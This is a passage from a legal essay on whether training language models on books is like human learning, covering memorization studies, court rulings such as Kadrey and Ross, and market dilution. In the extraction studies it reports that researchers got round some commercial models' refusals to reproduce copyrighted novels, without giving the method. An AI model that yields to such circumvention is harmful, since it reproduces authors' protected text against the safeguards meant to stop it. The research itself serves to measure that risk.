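A supporter of the limits view could accept this and combine the two grounds. Human limits would explain why lawmakers gave readers such a broad freedom without worrying about how some might use it, and personhood would explain why an unusual reader keeps it. A model with no claim to be a person could qualify only on the first ground, which it would not meet.

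### Where to draw the line

The limits view also needs a threshold for how much learning is too much. Suppose a developer trains a small model on 500 thrillers of 80,000 words each. That is 40 million words, which the student could read in under four years at two hours a day. If human limits are measured by the volume of reading, the developer has stayed within them and should be as free as the student. A supporter might answer that speed matters too, since the computer finishes much sooner, but any limit set in words or hours will look arbitrary.

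In *Jones*, Alito concluded that the police had "surely" crossed the line into a search before the fourth week of tracking ended, without saying on which day. A court could likewise decide that learning from ten trillion words crosses a line without deciding whether learning from 500 thrillers does. Copyright already uses some arbitrary numbers. Under the classroom guidelines, for example, a teacher may hand out up to 250 words of a poem, and teachers find it useful to know where they are safe.

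The U.S. Supreme Court has since become less willing to let the length of tracking decide whether it is a search. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police investigating the robbery of a credit union had obtained about two hours of Okello Chatrie's location data from Google. The government argued that two hours was too short to count as a search, and Alito, now in dissent, agreed. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that obtaining the data was a search however short the period. The police could pick whichever hours they wanted from a record of nearly everywhere a person had been, so a short extract didn't make the tool less powerful.

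A copyright rule on this model would apply to all machine training, whatever the amount. Developers and courts would find it easy to follow, but it would also cover training on the 500 thrillers and a scholar's experiment on a home computer. Because it would restrict some machines that learn no more than a person could, it would fit the reasoning behind the limits view less well than an arbitrary limit on the amount of training would.

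Another difficulty for this view is that small effects add up. About 1.8 million people reading for an hour a day would get through ten trillion words in a year, so the readers of one large city could match the estimate for GPT-4. Some of them will go on to write thrillers that compete with Bartz's. Each reader is slow and forgetful, but together they read and remember a great deal, and the law has always tolerated their combined effect on authors.

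The best answer to this is that 1.8 million readers buy many copies, or borrow copies that libraries have bought, and some of them go on to buy the author's next novel. Authors' earnings therefore grow, at least roughly, with the number of people who learn from their books. Anthropic, however, could train on *The Lost Night* after buying a single copy. This is a good reason to make developers pay more than the price of one book, but a much weaker reason to forbid the training.

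### Charging for scale

Brauneis reaches a similar conclusion about what a developer should pay if a court finds that its training was not fair use. He thinks a human learner would owe the profit on a single copy, but this seems to him too little for a developer, because a service like ChatGPT may have ten million or more paying subscribers. He would base the developer's damages on a reasonable fee for a training licence, and would not count the value of the model's output unless that output closely resembles a training work. He also doubts that courts should order a model's destruction unless it has memorized a substantial number of works, so in most cases the developer would keep the model.

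Lawmakers could also restrict what models produce. The U.S. Copyright Office thinks effective restrictions on outputs can make the training more transformative. A developer might have its model refuse requests for excerpts from copyrighted works, or refuse to write expressive works at all, in which case the model couldn't do much of what a novel does for its readers.

Rules like these follow Surden's advice about replacing a lost constraint. The old constraint usually stopped harmless conduct as well as harmful conduct, so a new rule can be narrower. Because people read slowly, nobody could learn from every thriller in print and then produce thousands more, and no scholar could compare the endings of a million novels. A fee or a limit on outputs could address the mass production of thrillers without restricting the scholar.

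A court would have difficulty setting a fee, because a judge who rules on fair use can only excuse the copying or refuse to. Alito thought in *Jones* that a legislature was better placed to draw detailed lines when technology changes quickly. His example was wiretapping. Soon after the Court brought wiretapping under the Fourth Amendment in 1967, Congress passed a comprehensive statute that has governed most of it since.

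If Congress wrote such a statute for training, a developer that paid the fee and obeyed the output rules could train on *The Lost Night* without asking Bartz. Supporters of the process view could accept much of this, because the learning itself would remain free. The two sides would still disagree about what developers may do until Congress acts. Supporters of the process view think developers may train on books they have lawfully acquired unless a new law says otherwise, while supporters of the limits view think developers need permission or some other excuse for their copies, because the student's freedom was never meant for developers.

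## Do models learn and remember as people do?

Supporters of the process view and the limits view disagree about what a model keeps from its training text. On the process view, a model learns from *The Lost Night* roughly as the student does, keeping the technique but not the text. On the limits view, the model may retain Bartz's sentences, which the student soon forgets. The non-expressive use view also depends on what a model keeps, because Sag's exemption covers only models that don't pass on the original expression. The personhood view is the only one that doesn't, since its supporters would exclude a model even if it learned exactly as the student does.

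How people and models learn is a separate question from what they retain. Researchers have much better evidence about retention, and courts have focused more on it.

### Learning to use language

A training program predicts every token of *The Lost Night*, including the commas, and adjusts the model's weights according to the error. The student reads selectively. She may skim the descriptions and read the last page of each chapter three times because she wants to learn how to write chapter endings. She can also write an ending of her own and see whether a friend turns the page.

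Children learn to talk with help from the world around them. A parent who says "cup" is often holding one, and a child who says it may get a drink, whereas the text in a training set does not respond to what a model produces.

The contrast isn't complete, though. People also seem to predict upcoming words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites experiments in which how unlikely a model rated each word helped to predict how long people took to read it. Developers also train models through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts, and this is closer to learning by doing. But the dispute over books is mainly about the earlier stage, when the model learns to predict text.

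Models need far more language than children do. Children reach roughly adult grammar by about age five, after hearing some 50 million words. Developers typically train large models on trillions. If the estimate of ten trillion words for GPT-4 is right, that model processed 200,000 times as much language as a five-year-old has heard.

Since 2023, researchers have held a yearly competition, BabyLM, to see how well models can learn from about as much language as a child gets. Entrants train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. A common test consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, like "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and a model scores a point when it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. In a comparison of several rounds by Bazin and colleagues, the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training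 on 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and a majority vote among them scores 96%.

The models did worse, though, on the constructions that linguists find most revealing. To turn "the man who is tall is happy" into a question, a child has to move the second "is". Models trained on transcripts of conversations with children tended to follow the simpler rule of moving whichever came first. On a test of constructions like this, a model trained on 10 million words scored 65%, where guessing would score 50%. On questions, it barely beat guessing even when trained on 50 million words.

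The entrants' models also had an advantage over children because they could go through the same text repeatedly. Ten passes over 100 million words is a billion words, about twenty times what the five-year-old has heard. The organizers did not limit entrants to ten passes until the third round. In the second round they added pictures, which ought to help if children learn words partly by looking at things. But according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), no entry in that part of the competition beat the organizers' baseline models.

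The strongest evidence that models learn differently from children concerns the kind of text they are trained on rather than the amount. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children did no better on the grammar test than models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. A two-year-old who heard only encyclopedia articles would presumably learn to talk much less well than one who heard conversation. Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from child-directed speech across the studies, and they conclude that children and models process language differently. They don't conclude that children must be born with grammatical rules, since other models might succeed where today's small ones fail.

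It isn't obvious that any of this should matter to copyright. A slow learner is as free to read as a quick one. If training is permitted because it extracts techniques that nobody owns, a developer can admit that its model needed a million novels to learn what the student learned from ten. Using so many novels helps the developer's case in one way, because the model probably draws less on any one of them, but hurts it in another, because the developer has to copy them all. Judging by the figures on data, training is an odd and wasteful way to learn, but that doesn't yet make it a legally different activity.

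### What people keep

The evidence on human memory is older and fits the Copyright Office's phrase "imperfect impressions" fairly well. In 1967 the psychologist Jacqueline Sachs played recorded passages to 96 people and tested them on one sentence from each. In one passage, a man sent a letter to Galileo. Listeners afterwards heard either the original sentence again or an altered one, and had to say whether it had changed. Some alterations affected only the wording, such as by making the sentence passive, while others reversed the meaning, so that Galileo sent the letter.

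When tested immediately, people noticed changes to both the meaning and the wording of a sentence. After 80 more syllables of the passage, or about 27 seconds, they still noticed changes in meaning but did little better than chance at noticing changes in wording.

Over longer periods, people change the content as well. Frederic Bartlett, a psychologist at Cambridge, had people read a Native American story called "The War of the Ghosts" twice and write it down from memory about fifteen minutes later, then again after longer intervals, sometimes of years. The retellings became shorter and more conventional. People changed canoes to boats, and left out the supernatural parts or gave them ordinary explanations. Bartlett concluded that people rebuild a story each time from a few remembered details and their general expectations.

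These experiments fit the process view's picture of the student, who remembers the gist of *The Lost Night* and forgets the sentences. But Sachs's listeners heard each passage only once, and nobody had asked them to memorize it. People can remember exact words if they encounter them often enough or work at it. Actors learn whole plays, and many people can recite a prayer or song from childhood. Comparisons with models should allow for repetition, because a famous passage may appear thousands of times in a model's training data.

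### What models keep

A model can't store everything its developer trains it on. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured the limit by training small models on random strings. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting them by storing them. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter (an adjustable number in the model). *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that such estimates range from 2 to 4 bits.

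Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about seven terabytes of text. At their rate its capacity is

8,000,000,000 parameters × 3.6 bits = 28,800,000,000 bits, or 3.6 gigabytes

which is about one two-thousandth of the size of the text. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real writing, the models memorized until they were full and then relied increasingly on general patterns. This is good evidence against the idea that a model is a compressed library of everything in its training set.

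The average is poor evidence that a model contains no books, because it doesn't show how the model divides its capacity among texts. By the same arithmetic, a model with 70 billion parameters has about 31.5 gigabytes of capacity. A novel of 80,000 words takes up roughly half a megabyte as plain text, so the model would have room for more than 60,000 novels if it stored nothing else.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues measured memorization book by book, testing 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. (Mark Lemley also co-wrote *Fair Learning*.) For overlapping passages throughout each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50 (about 37 words). They counted a passage as memorized if that probability was at least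 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds because the probabilities of the tokens multiply. A model that gave each correct token a 90% probability would have only a 0.5% chance of producing all 50.

Most of the models had memorized very little of most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984*. Starting from the opening words of *Harry Potter*, the researchers got it to produce an almost exact copy of the 304-page book. Yet the same model had memorized only about 0.6% of passages sampled at random from the collection of pirated books that Meta had used. A defendant could accurately cite that average, but it doesn't reflect how much of J. K. Rowling's book the model had memorized.

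It is hard to predict how much of a given book a given model can reproduce. If we count only passages with at least a 1% chance of appearing, Llama could reproduce 91% of *Harry Potter* and 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who was suing Meta at the time. With a threshold of 0.1%, it could reproduce about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while two Chinese models of similar size could reproduce 4% and 6%. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Llama's figure was about 12.5%, but it rose to nearly 80% when the researchers gave the model much more of the text before each passage, just as people remember more when someone reads them the preceding lines.

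Morris and colleagues object to this kind of test in principle. A model can complete a sum correctly without having seen it, so producing a text doesn't prove that the model stored it. Cooper and colleagues had partly answered this objection by trying their method on four books published after Llama's training ended. Apart from copyright notices and well-known quotations, nothing came near the threshold.

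The same group developed the answer further in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, July 2026). They matched each book with a later one by the same author that the model could not have seen. They treat the highest probability the model gave to any original passage of the later book as the limit of good guessing, and count passages of the earlier book with a higher probability as memorized. By this measure, Llama had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

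But a passage can count as "memorized" here even if the model is extremely unlikely to reproduce it. For some passages, a person prompting the model a thousand times a second would need several times the age of the universe to see them. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. The remaining 56% that counted as memorized had left a detectable trace in the weights, but nobody could recover the text by prompting the model.

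Companies usually add safeguards before they sell access to a model. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 on thirteen books, mostly ones that Llama was known to have memorized. The researchers gave each model the start of a book and asked it to continue. Two models continued the text, while the other two did so only after the researchers got around their refusals. To avoid counting coincidences, the researchers ignored matches of under 100 words.

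| Model | Share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* recovered | Did the researchers have to get round refusals? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | Yes |

The settings differed from model to model, so the table doesn't rank the companies. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, and all four models failed to reproduce *The Duchess War*, a little-known romance. But Claude produced almost all of two novels in copyright, *Harry Potter* and *1984*. Judge Alsup had only assumed that Anthropic's models could do something like this. *The Lost Night* was not among the thirteen books.

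Exact matching can also miss near-verbatim copying, even when the differences are too small to matter to a court comparing two novels. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) includes a passage that the model had no chance of reproducing exactly but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five tokens changed.

Other measurements overstate how much models memorize. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), researchers trained three commercial models further on novels, then tested them on 81 other books. They reported that a model could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026) disputes this result in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. The researchers had given the model a detailed summary of each excerpt, about half as long as the excerpt, and collected a hundred attempts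 at writing out the excerpt. They then counted any run of five words that appeared anywhere in the book. With that many attempts, phrases like "two cups on the table" will turn up by chance.

Cooper accepts that some of the longer matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real, and thinks it quite plausible that further training could expose a lot of memorized text. But he objects that the study didn't compare the results with those for books the models had never seen. A comparison with people would have been interesting too. Given the same summaries and a hundred tries, the student would also produce many five-word runs from a novel she had never opened. Cooper wrote the note because people preparing lawsuits had asked him whether they could cite the figure.

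Like Sachs's listeners, the models lose the wording of most of what they process and tend to keep what they encounter repeatedly. Models from different companies had memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, which contain lines widely quoted online. But no reader memorizes an entire novel by accident. An actor who knows *Hamlet* set out to learn it, whereas Meta presumably didn't intend Llama to recite *Harry Potter*. Researchers don't fully understand why a model memorizes one book and not another.

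### Two courts on what is in the weights

In November 2025, two European courts ruled a week apart on whether a model itself can be an illegal copy, and they reached opposite conclusions.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London considered the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty, which licenses photographs, had dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could in principle be an infringing copy. But she held that a model that had never stored or reproduced Getty's pictures was not a copy of them, even though the developers had made copies to train it.

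In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court considered the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, showed that ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics in response to simple requests. OpenAI replied that its models hold only what they have learned from the training data as a whole, and that users were responsible for what they asked for. The court rejected both arguments. It held that the lyrics were in the weights, that storing them as probabilities instead of words made no difference, and that OpenAI had infringed by storing them and by reproducing them for users. The European exception for text and data mining did not apply, because it covers copies made for analysis and not a lasting copy inside the product.

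Neither ruling is final. In December 2025 the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the infringing-copy point, and in January 2026 Ahmed and colleagues reported that the Munich ruling was under appeal.

The two decisions conflict less than the headlines suggested. On the evidence before Smith, the model stored none of the pictures, while the Munich judges had the lyrics before them. A British court that saw Llama produce *Harry Potter* from its opening words might well find a copy in the model, and a German court might find no copy of *Sandman Slim*. If the measurements by Cooper and his colleagues are right, whether a model contains its training data varies by book and by model, so a court has to examine each combination separately. Cooper and his colleagues think this may make it impossible for authors to bring class actions over memorization.

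Memorization can also expose a developer to liability that an exception for training doesn't cover. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (Stober and Dornis, 2025) treats it as a separate problem from fair use and the European mining exceptions. Under the Munich ruling, for example, a developer might be entitled to copy a song to analyse it but not to keep it in the weights.

### Whether memorizing is copying

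Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, argue that courts shouldn't be so quick to infer infringement from memorization, mainly because information about a work isn't necessarily a copy of it. They doubt, for example, that an encrypted file counts as a copy if nobody has the key, even though it contains everything in the original. They also point to experiments in which researchers used brain scans to reconstruct pictures that people had looked at. The scans show that people's brains held information about the pictures, but not that they held copies, because the reconstruction software had learned from other images how to fill in what was missing.

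Extracting text from a model, they say, often works similarly. The person extracting it supplies part of the text, knows what to look for and keeps trying. Under American law, someone who uses a machine to copy a work may count as the one who copied it, and the machine's owner may not be liable.

James Grimmelmann and Cooper take the other side. They argue that any text that comes out of a model must have been in it, since a model "is not a magical portal" to somewhere else. Under the US Code, something counts as a copy if a person can perceive the work from it with the help of a machine, and a set of weights that yields *Harry Potter* seems to fit that definition.

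The figures for *The Da Vinci Code* suggest that both sides are describing something real. The passages that would take longer than the age of the universe to appear are a lot like the encrypted file without a key. But the researchers extracted *Harry Potter* from Llama using only the opening words and ordinary software, without knowing the rest of the book, so in that case the model behaved much more like a strange file format than like a brain scan. Haviv and colleagues accept that some models contain copies, but their general description of extraction as noisy and unreliable doesn't fit this book.

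They are more convincing when they say that memorization and infringement can each occur without the other. A model may memorize a telephone number or a standard legal notice, which no one owns, and it may infringe without having memorized anything in particular. For example, an image generator can draw Super Mario in a pose that appears in none of its training pictures, and the result is still recognizably Nintendo's character. A test for stored passages alone would miss this. The same is true of human writers. The student could know *The Lost Night* by heart and write nothing that infringes, or forget every sentence and still borrow too much of its plot.

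A model can memorize a book without reducing the author's sales. To extract *Harry Potter* from Claude, Ahmed and colleagues had to get past its refusals and then send 480 requests, at a cost of about $120. Buying the paperback would be a cheaper and easier way to read it.

### What likeness would prove

Suppose neuroscientists discovered that the student's brain learns from novels by the same procedure that adjusts a model's weights. This would establish the second premise of the process view, that training is learning, but its proponents would still need a reason to excuse the copies that Anthropic made and the student didn't. The discovery also wouldn't persuade anyone who thinks the student is free to read because she has opinions to form. It might even be unwelcome to developers, because the law holds human learners responsible for what they reproduce without knowing it. A court found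 that George Harrison had infringed copyright by subconsciously copying a song.

Proof that models and people learn differently would settle just as little. Google won the lawsuit over its book search, which doesn't learn as a person does. Lemley and Casey's argument requires only that a developer copies books to reach the parts that copyright doesn't protect. A model that also keeps the protected parts damages that argument, so measurements of memorization matter more to it than research on children or brains. A developer can say with some justification that the model took little of the text of a book like *Sandman Slim*, but not of *Harry Potter*.

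The weights of most models hold most books very imperfectly. Supporters of the limits view must therefore also concede that, if human learning was tolerable because people forget, most training meets the same standard for most authors' work.

When a model does remember a text, the important difference from a person may be that others can copy the model's memory. A woman who knew *Harry Potter* by heart couldn't hand out copies of her memory, but people downloaded Llama 3.1 70B from one website 105,029 times in May 2025. If the model's weights contain the novel, each download included a copy of it, even if Llama had learned the novel exactly as she did.

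## Do speed and competition change the case?

A model that retains nothing of *The Lost Night* could still reduce Andrea Bartz's sales by generating other thrillers. The student could compete with Bartz in the same way, and nobody thinks Bartz could stop her. But the student might take two years to finish a thriller, while a model could produce one much faster. Judges disagree about whether that speed turns ordinary competition into a reason to restrict the model's training.

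### The schoolchildren comparison

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California called Judge Alsup's comparison of training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write an "inapt analogy." A child who learns to write becomes one more writer, but a model, he said, lets a single person produce countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity.

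Thirteen authors, most of them well-known novelists, had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and training its Llama models on them. Some copyright professors supporting them argued, much as the plaintiffs in *Bartz* had, that training was like reading and so wasn't a new use of the books.

Chhabria disagreed for two reasons. First, a training program guesses each word and corrects the guess, and nobody reads a book that way. Second, Meta was building a tool that anyone could write with, which could multiply creative work far more than teaching individuals does.

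Scale therefore helped Meta on the first fair use factor, purpose, and Chhabria found its use highly transformative. But scale counted against developers on the fourth factor, market harm, which he considered more important. It can count on both sides because a tool that helps people write many more books is useful for the same reason that it threatens existing authors. Chhabria expected training on copyrighted works without permission to be illegal in most cases.

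### Sales lost to books that copy nothing

Chhabria considered three ways in which training might damage the market for a book. The first was that the model might reproduce the book, but neither side's expert had got Llama to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks of the plaintiffs' books. The second was that authors might lose fees for training licences. He refused to count those fees because every unlicensed use involves a missed fee, so copyright owners would always win on market harm.

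The third possibility was market dilution, a loss of sales caused by a large number of competing works that don't copy the original. For example, someone might buy a romance novel written by a model instead of one written by a person, even if the two don't share a sentence.

He expected the damage to vary. Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate* would keep its readers, while lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson might lose theirs. Machine-written mysteries would hardly affect Agatha Christie's sales, but they could stop the next Agatha Christie from selling enough books to keep writing. He thought news articles and gardening guides were more exposed than most novels, because people care less about who wrote them.

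Chhabria also said that a court should count only the additional harm that comes from training on copyrighted books. It should therefore compare the present market with one in which developers trained their models without those books, not with one in which language models don't exist. A model trained only on books whose copyright has expired might also flood the market, and authors would have no copyright claim against its developer.

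The thirteen authors had proved almost none of this. They hadn't mentioned dilution in their complaint or in their own request for judgment. Their evidence was a short passage in an expert's report about articles describing AI-generated books "flooding Amazon". Chhabria wanted to know whether Llama could write such books, whether they competed with a book like Sarah Silverman's memoir, how many sales they took, and how much of the damage came from training on copyrighted works. Meta's expert found no effect on the authors' sales.

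Chhabria ruled for Meta, though he admitted that his conclusion about market harm might be "in significant tension with reality". The ruling affects only the thirteen authors who sued. His comments on dilution weren't necessary to the result, and other judges needn't adopt them.

### Whether readers accept the substitute

Four months later, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon supplied some of the missing evidence in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025). They asked writers trained in leading American creative writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 prize-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. They gave the same instructions to three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

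Readers then saw pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. They chose the better written passage, or the one closer to the author's style. The readers were 28 of the trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

The researchers repeated the comparison after fine-tuning ChatGPT (training it further on a narrower set of texts). They did this for 30 of the authors, using one author's complete works each time.

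They reported the results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic here than they are. If readers choose the model's passage with probability *p*, then

odds ratio = (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))²

After fine-tuning, the odds ratio for trained writers judging style was 8.16, which means they chose the model's passage 74% of the time, not eight times out of nine. The table gives all the results as percentages. Those from before fine-tuning were calculated from the published odds ratios with the same formula.

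| Readers and question | Chose the model before fine-tuning | Chose the model after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality of writing | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality of writing | 57% | 70% |

Before fine-tuning, the trained writers strongly preferred work by people, while the general readers already slightly preferred the models' prose. Fine-tuning also removed many of the clichés that made the models' prose recognizable. A commercial detector flagged 97% of the models' passages as machine-written before fine-tuning, but only 3% afterward.

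Fine-tuning on one author's works and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that the median is about 0.3% of what the trained writers would charge for a manuscript of that length, which implies a fee of roughly $27,000. The comparison excludes turning the raw text into a publishable novel, which could easily cost more than generating it.

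The readers in this contest compared a model's imitation of Atwood with another writer's imitation of her, so the results don't show that anyone would rather read the model than Atwood herself. Nobody had to buy anything, and 450 words is too short to test a plot.

The experiment does help answer Chhabria's question about what the copying adds. The same company's model became a much better competitor after it trained on one author's books. But most developers train on millions of books to build general-purpose models, like those in the first round. Those models date from 2024, so current ones can probably do better. On this evidence, the clearest threat to an author comes from a model fine-tuned to write like her.

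### What is known about sales

Evidence about actual sales is much thinner. In *Kadrey*, Meta's expert looked at sales of the plaintiffs' books and of other books in the training data after Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, and found no discernible change. This analysis covers only a short period after one model's release, when people could already write books with several other models. Most of the plaintiffs were also famous, and Chhabria thought famous authors had the least to fear. The finding is a fair answer to a claim that Llama had already reduced the thirteen plaintiffs' sales, but it is weak evidence about the effect on an unknown romance writer.

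The articles about Amazon have a different weakness. A thousand new machine-written romances do little harm if nobody buys them, although they may still make other books harder to find.

A better study would follow little-known authors in genres where machine-written books are common and compare their sales with those of similar authors in other genres. But this would still measure the effect of language models in general. To isolate the effect of training on copyrighted books, researchers would also have to estimate how well machine-written books would have sold without that training.

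### Competition from one's own readers

If better data showed that models take sales from authors like Bartz, developers could reply that copyright has never protected authors from competition by people who learned from them. Thriller writers learn from other thriller writers and then compete with them for readers.

Meta made a version of this argument in *Kadrey*, relying on *Sega v. Accolade*, in which the court excused Accolade's copying even though its games competed with Sega's. Judge Chhabria answered that Accolade's games hadn't benefited from the creative expression in Sega's code, whereas models write better because they trained on good prose.

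That answer would also apply to the student, who writes better for having read *The Lost Night*. The learning privilege allows people to learn technique from good prose, so such learning can't be what makes competition unfair.

Meta again differs from the student because it made copies. It relied on fair use to excuse them, so the court had to consider the effect on the market. No court will ever consider how the student's novels affected Bartz's sales, because the student made no copies to excuse. Chhabria's theory therefore doesn't apply to ordinary readers, however much they go on to write.

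Chhabria's reasoning could also apply to people. Suppose a publisher photocopies Bartz's *The Lost Night* for two hundred ghostwriters, who study it and produce a thousand thrillers a year. The publisher needs a legal excuse for the photocopies, and a court following Chhabria could count the thousand thrillers against the publisher. If the publisher buys two hundred paperbacks instead, Bartz has no claim, although the same thousand thrillers compete with her book.

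This makes the theory fairer to machines than it first appears, but it also shows how poorly the theory fits the harm. A claim requires that somebody made a copy, even though the flood depends on how fast somebody can write. An engineer might one day build a machine that views each page through a camera, adjusts its weights and keeps no image for more than an instant. That machine might never make a copy in the legal sense, yet it would write as fast as Llama.

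Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, objects to the dilution theory on other grounds, calling dilution a speculative, collective harm for which individual rights are "a poor fit". If Claude's thrillers take readers from Bartz, her novel probably contributed very little to those thrillers. Anthropic could delete the novel from the training set and Claude would write about as well.

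Chhabria's partial answer is that courts applying the fourth factor ask what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did, so a judge may add up millions of small contributions when deciding whether the copying was fair. But adding them up doesn't determine how much of the total Bartz should receive. Sag doesn't rule out every claim of this sort, because he accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" may count as market harm in some circumstances.

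They also differ on how broadly to read the purpose of copyright. Chhabria wrote that the law's main aim is to preserve people's incentive to create. But he also quoted the Supreme Court's statement that copyright's goal is the "broad public availability" of literature and the other arts, and a large supply of cheap novels that people enjoy would make literature more available. The public loses only if these novels discourage people from writing books that readers would have valued more. That may well happen, but lost sales alone don't prove it.

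### A search tool that wrote nothing

An appeals court has ruled on a case in which the developer's product competed with its source without reproducing it. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, the decision was the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote the opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* for three judges of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, on September 29, 2026. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which briefly summarize the points of law in judicial opinions. Ross, a company founded by three students, wanted to build a program that answered lawyers' questions with passages from those opinions.

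Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages, which the contractor labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The memo writers used thousands of Thomson Reuters's headnotes to frame the questions. The trial judge compared the texts and held that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

The appeals court agreed that the use wasn't fair. Ross had run advertisements comparing its product with Westlaw, and its executives hoped customers would replace Westlaw with it. Some law firms did switch, which is more direct evidence of lost business than anyone produced in *Kadrey*. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that Montgomery-Reeves treated the training as an intermediate step towards a competing service and called the use "minimally transformative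 at best".

She also described machine learning in a footnote as software "effectively learning to recognize patterns" in examples, but that description didn't help Ross. In her view, the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case" in which one company had copied another's material to compete with it.

Ross lost even though its program answered questions with passages from court opinions, which nobody owns, and didn't reproduce Westlaw's headnotes. To that extent the decision supports Chhabria, because a developer can't defend itself merely by showing that its product's output doesn't reproduce the plaintiff's work. But Ross built a direct substitute for a single service, so the court didn't have to decide whether a general-purpose model harms Bartz by helping thousands of people write thrillers. Montgomery-Reeves also pointed out that Ross's AI was not generative and created no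 new expression.

Lawyers nevertheless expect parties to test her reasoning in pending lawsuits over generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use and says the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that copyright doesn't protect the wording of an idea that people can express in only a few ways. Merger matters here because a headnote that closely follows a judge's own sentence leaves its editor little room for originality.

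The judges in these cases have also disagreed about licence fees. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, recounts that Stephanos Bibas, who decided *Ross* at trial, counted harm to a potential market for AI training data. Chhabria thought counting such a market was circular.

### The case in New York

The next important ruling may come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is hearing a group of lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft. The Authors Guild sued in September 2023 and the *New York Times* three months later. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide the fair use question without a trial. He accepted 56 briefs from outsiders in November and had not yet ruled when Hendrix wrote on November 11.

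The companies argue that their models learn from the works and don't reproduce them, while the publishers say the companies used unlicensed copies to build competing products. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, and that several of the briefs attack the dilution theory. Newspapers may be better placed than novelists to prove dilution, since Chhabria thought a model able to report current events accurately could greatly harm the market for printed news.

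### Paying authors without stopping the training

A court can reject a fair use defence without shutting a model down. Chhabria reasoned that a developer that loses can buy licences, and he called it "nonsense" to suggest that a ruling against Meta would end the development of language models.

Meta had tried to license books. Its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million, between 3% and 5% of the $2 billion to $3 billion the company expected to earn from generative AI in 2025. But individual authors usually held the training rights, and no organization licensed them collectively. Some publishers apparently didn't reply, and only one named a price. Meta gave up after finding that a pirate library contained most of the books it had been negotiating for.

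The Copyright Alliance told Stein that "robust" licensing markets now exist. Its examples include agreements between the *New York Times* and Amazon, Getty Images and Perplexity, and Universal Music and Stability AI. In each of these, one seller controls a large catalogue. Sag replies that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible, and that payments for access to files or to avoid a lawsuit don't show that a wider market exists. Both may be right about different material, since a developer can negotiate with a record label but not with everyone who has posted on a forum.

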